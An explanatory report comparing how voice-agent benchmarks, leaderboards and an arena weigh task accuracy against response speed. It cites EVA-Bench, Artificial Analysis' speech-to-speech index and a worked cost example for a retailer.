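ServiceNow, a business software company, tested 20 voice agents on 50 simulated airline calls. Its researchers reported in Hugging Face's *A New Framework for Evaluating Voice Agents (EVA)* (2026) that agents that completed more tasks tended to give callers a worse experience. A follow-up, *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), tested 12 systems on 213 scenarios, which also covered IT support and human resources in healthcare. Each system attempted each scenario five times with a simulated caller.

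A call passes on accuracy if the database ends in the right state, the agent follows its instructions without serious errors, and it speaks names, codes and amounts correctly. The last check catches errors that checking the database would miss, such as when GPT-Realtime-1.5 read out a ten-digit identifier without its final digit. A call passes on experience if the agent speaks at the right times, keeps its answers short and moves the conversation forward.

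The table shows seven of the systems. The wait is the average time from the end of the caller's speech to the start of the agent's response, measured from the simulated caller's timestamps.

| System | Type | Passed on accuracy | Passed on experience | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova-3, GPT-5.4 and Sonic 3 | Cascade | 50.4% | 0.7% | 3.94 s |
| Scribe, Gemini 3 Flash and Eleven v3 | Cascade | 49.0% | 2.4% | 4.16 s |
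| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | Native | 46.7% | 56.6% | 1.80 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | Native | 29.2% | 58.9% | 2.29 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash with separate synthesiser | Hybrid | 43.1% | 0.0% | 7.47 s |
| Whisper, Qwen3.5 and Voxtral | Cascade | 20.5% | 27.3% | 2.25 s |
| GPT-Realtime-mini | Native | 16.3% | 40.6% | 1.48 s |

The systems in the first four rows form the frontier. No system exceeded 50% on both measures, and only GPT-Realtime-1.5 exceeded 40% on both. Among the cascades, the three most accurate took more than 5 seconds on average to respond when they used a tool, while the two with the best experience scores took less than 2.7 seconds but passed only about 20% of calls on accuracy.

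The trade-off is weaker when all designs are compared. GPT-Realtime-1.5 was nearly as accurate as the best cascade, and their intervals overlap, but callers waited less than half as long. The cascades also ran without common time-saving methods, such as starting the language model before the turn is confirmed. Bogavelli and colleagues expect tuning to raise the scores, so part of the trade-off may come from the default settings.

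The experience scores look extreme partly because of the pass rule. EVA gives an uninterrupted answer without a tool full marks for timing if it arrives between 0.5 and 2 seconds after the caller stops. Later answers lose marks steadily, reaching zero at 3.5 seconds. With a tool, full marks last until 3 seconds and the score reaches zero at 5. An answer that takes 3 seconds would therefore score 0.33 without a tool and 1 with one. Small differences in delay change these scores only slightly, but EVA then fails any call that averages below 0.8. The three native speech models averaged 0.82 to 0.83 and every other system averaged below 0.6, so the rule separates the two groups sharply. The 0.7% for the most accurate cascade does not mean that callers would find 99% of its calls intolerable.

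The scale also gives a score of only 0.7 to an answer that comes after 200 ms, the typical gap between speakers in human conversation. The researchers set its limits to suit the speeds of current agents, and they expect to raise the 0.8 pass mark as agents get faster.

In EVA's results, Ultravox and a cascade built on Parakeet, Gemma and Kokoro both took an average of 4.8 seconds to respond. Bogavelli and colleagues counted a response as on time if it came between 0.2 and 2.75 seconds, or up to 4 seconds if it used a tool. Ultravox was on time in 46% of turns and the cascade in 33%. Ultravox took 1.4 seconds without a tool and 7.0 with one, while the cascade took more than 4 seconds either way.

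Running every scenario five times also showed that an agent can pass a scenario once without passing it reliably. GPT-Realtime-1.5 passed on accuracy at least once in 71% of scenarios. To estimate how often it would pass five times in a row, the researchers raised its pass rate on each scenario to the fifth power and averaged the results, which gave 28%. An agent that passes a scenario four times out of five has only a 33% chance of passing it five times in a row.

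### What a reasoning setting buys

A buyer can also adjust a single service's balance between speed and correct answers by changing its reasoning setting, which OpenAI offers for its GPT-Realtime-2 models and Google for some Gemini Live models.

The figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* in early December 2026. The leaderboard lists some models once for each setting. Its time to first audio is the average time a model takes to generate its first piece of audio across the spoken puzzles of Big Bench Audio. The definition leaves out when timing starts.

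| Model | Reasoning | Big Bench Audio | τ-Voice tasks | Time to first audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2 | Minimal | 71.8% | 30.8% | 1.12 s |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | High | 96.6% | 39.8% | 1.14 s |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | Minimal | 86.8% | 38.0% | 0.97 s |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | High | 95.8% | 45.7% | 1.21 s |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 Mini | Minimal | 62.7% | 22.5% | 0.85 s |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 Mini | High | 74.7% | 29.4% | 4.28 s |
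| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | Minimal | 71.3% | 26.2% | 0.96 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | High | 96.6% | 37.7% | 2.99 s |

More reasoning raised every score, by 9 to 25 points on the puzzles and 7 to 12 on the customer-service tasks. The added delay varied far more, at 0.24 seconds for GPT-Realtime-2.1 and 3.4 seconds for the Mini version, so a developer has to measure it for each model.

A model's response delay can also change while its name stays the same. At high effort, GPT-Realtime-2's time to first audio fell from 2.33 seconds in June to 1.14 seconds in December, while its puzzle score did not change. The cause could be faster servers, which would help callers, or the model starting to speak before it has finished reasoning, which would not. Time to first audio is not enough to distinguish between these causes.

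First-audio latency may also understate GPT-Live's delay. GPT-Live completed 74.5% of the τ-Voice tasks with GPT-6 Astra at medium effort and 59.3% with GPT-6 Sol at low effort, yet its first audio came only 0.1 seconds later with Astra. The voice model may have spoken before Astra finished reasoning, so the latency figure may not include Astra's reasoning time. OpenAI's evaluation guide attributes reasoning and task quality to the two models together. A fair test of delay should also cover both models, by measuring the time to the first content of the answer rather than to the first audio.

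### Letting people vote

Testers can also let the people on the call weigh speed against correct answers. In August, Artificial Analysis launched an arena in which paid participants complete the same task with two anonymous systems, one after the other, and must then choose the one they prefer. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) describes 35 tasks, 15 of which need tools, such as ordering a takeaway. The votes produce an Elo rating, a scale borrowed from chess on which a 400-point lead means ten people prefer the higher-rated system for every one who prefers the other.

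Participants weigh delay, voice and helpfulness themselves, so the tester does not have to set a deadline. But they judge what they hear and cannot see whether, for example, an order went through. Artificial Analysis therefore also calculates a task success rate, which is the share of tool tasks in which the system made the correct final tool call. It excludes conversations in which the participant strayed from the task.

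In August, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live with minimal reasoning had the highest rating, 1,046, but succeeded in only 74.6% of tasks. Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 succeeded in 94.7% but had a rating of 908. This rating gap means that about 69% of participants would prefer the Gemini agent. The company notes that some failed calls sounded as though the agent had done what it was asked.

Artificial Analysis found that ratings generally rose as time to first audio fell. The systems also differ in how natural they sound, and reviewed conversations suggested that this mattered too, so the pattern does not show how much speed alone matters. One comparison suggests it matters little. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live took 2 seconds longer to first audio with high reasoning than with minimal reasoning, yet the high-reasoning version came second with a rating of 1,014. Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*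 gives margins of error of about 30 points for both versions. However, the delays were measured on logic puzzles, and the model may have answered questions about a swimming pool's opening hours much faster.

High reasoning did not help Gemini complete the arena's tasks either. It succeeded 71.8% of the time with high reasoning and 74.6% with minimal reasoning, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The retailer's calls are probably more like the arena's than like logic puzzles, so it should check whether extra reasoning helps on its own tasks before accepting the delay.

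### The Artificial Analysis index

An index combines several scores into one by giving each a weight. Artificial Analysis introduced its Speech to Speech Index in June 2026 and has changed its components twice, both times in August.

| Version | Parts, equally weighted |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (June) | Big Bench Audio, turn-taking, τ-Voice |
| 1.1 (August) | Big Bench Audio, turn-taking, τ-Voice, arena preference |
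| 2.0 (August) | Big Bench Audio, τ-Voice, arena preference, task success |

The turn-taking part came from the first two versions of Full-Duplex-Bench. Time to first audio has never been part of the index and has its own column, so speed now counts only to the extent that it influences the arena's voters. To put preference on the same scale as the other parts, Artificial Analysis uses this formula, with the rating fixed at the point when the system first qualified for publication:

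arena score = 100 / (1 + 10^((800 − rating) / 400))

A system rated 1,000 gets 76, the percentage of people who would be expected to prefer it to one rated 800.

Changing the components of an index can change the ranking even if the systems stay the same. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-Realtime-1.5 an index score of 72.0 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live with high reasoning 69.5. In December, when the index no longer included turn-taking, they scored 68.8 and 70.9. GPT-Realtime-1.5 had been 21 points ahead on turn-taking. A retailer worried about callers who pause while reading out an order number would have more reason to trust the June ranking.

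Phonic 1.1 led in early December with 90.1, but it has no turn-taking score on the leaderboard, so it could not have appeared in the index under the June rules. The next table shows the leaders and adds a final column that gives speed a weight of 20%. The column uses an invented speed scale, from 100 points for an instant answer to zero for one that takes 2 seconds.

| System | Index | Time to first audio | Index with 20% for speed |
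|---|---|---|---|
| Phonic 1.1 (High) | 90.1 | 0.80 s | 84.1 |
| Phonic 1 (High) | 88.9 | 0.61 s | 85.0 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 85.5 | 0.81 s | 80.3 |
| Gemini 4 Live (High) | 84.7 | 0.39 s | 83.9 |
| GPT-Live-1 with Astra | 83.3 | 1.34 s | 73.2 |
| GPT-Live-1 with Sol | 82.5 | 1.24 s | 73.6 |
| Eleven Realtime Max | 80.1 | 0.57 s | 78.4 |

Giving speed enough weight in the ranking moves Phonic 1 above its successor, Gemini 4 Live above Grok, and Eleven Realtime Max above both versions of GPT-Live. Gemini 4 Live passes Grok when speed has a weight of only about 4%. Gemini 4 Live also has the shortest time to first audio of the seven systems while scoring 98.3% on Big Bench Audio, so a high reasoning setting no longer has to delay the first audio.

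Leaving speed out of an index altogether also has a drawback, because slow responses are not directly penalized. StepAudio 3 Realtime scores 99.7% on Big Bench Audio and has the highest turn-taking score on the leaderboard, 98.9%, but it takes 8.83 seconds to produce its first audio. It lacks the other scores needed for an index, but if it had them, this delay would not directly lower its result.

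An index value also needs a date. On 19 September, *Google Gemini 3.8 Live Scores 82.6% in Speech AI* (Blake, 2026) reported 82.6 for Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking and 81.5 for GPT-Live-1 with Astra. By December, the Gemini score had fallen to 79.1 and the GPT-Live-1 score had risen to 83.3. GPT-Realtime-2 with high reasoning still has the same τ-Voice task score as in June, 39.8%, so that figure probably comes from version 1.0, which is not comparable with version 2.0.

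The retailer has no reason to think that logic puzzles matter as much to it as completed orders, so instead of using equal weights for convenience, it could base the weights on what each failure costs. Suppose a wrong order costs £8 to put right and a caller who gives up because of the delay costs £2. Service A gets 5% of orders wrong and loses 4% of callers, while service B gets 3% wrong and loses 10%. The expected cost per call is 48p for A and 44p for B, so the slower, more accurate service is cheaper. If a wrong order costs only £4, A costs 28p and B costs 32p, so the faster service is cheaper.
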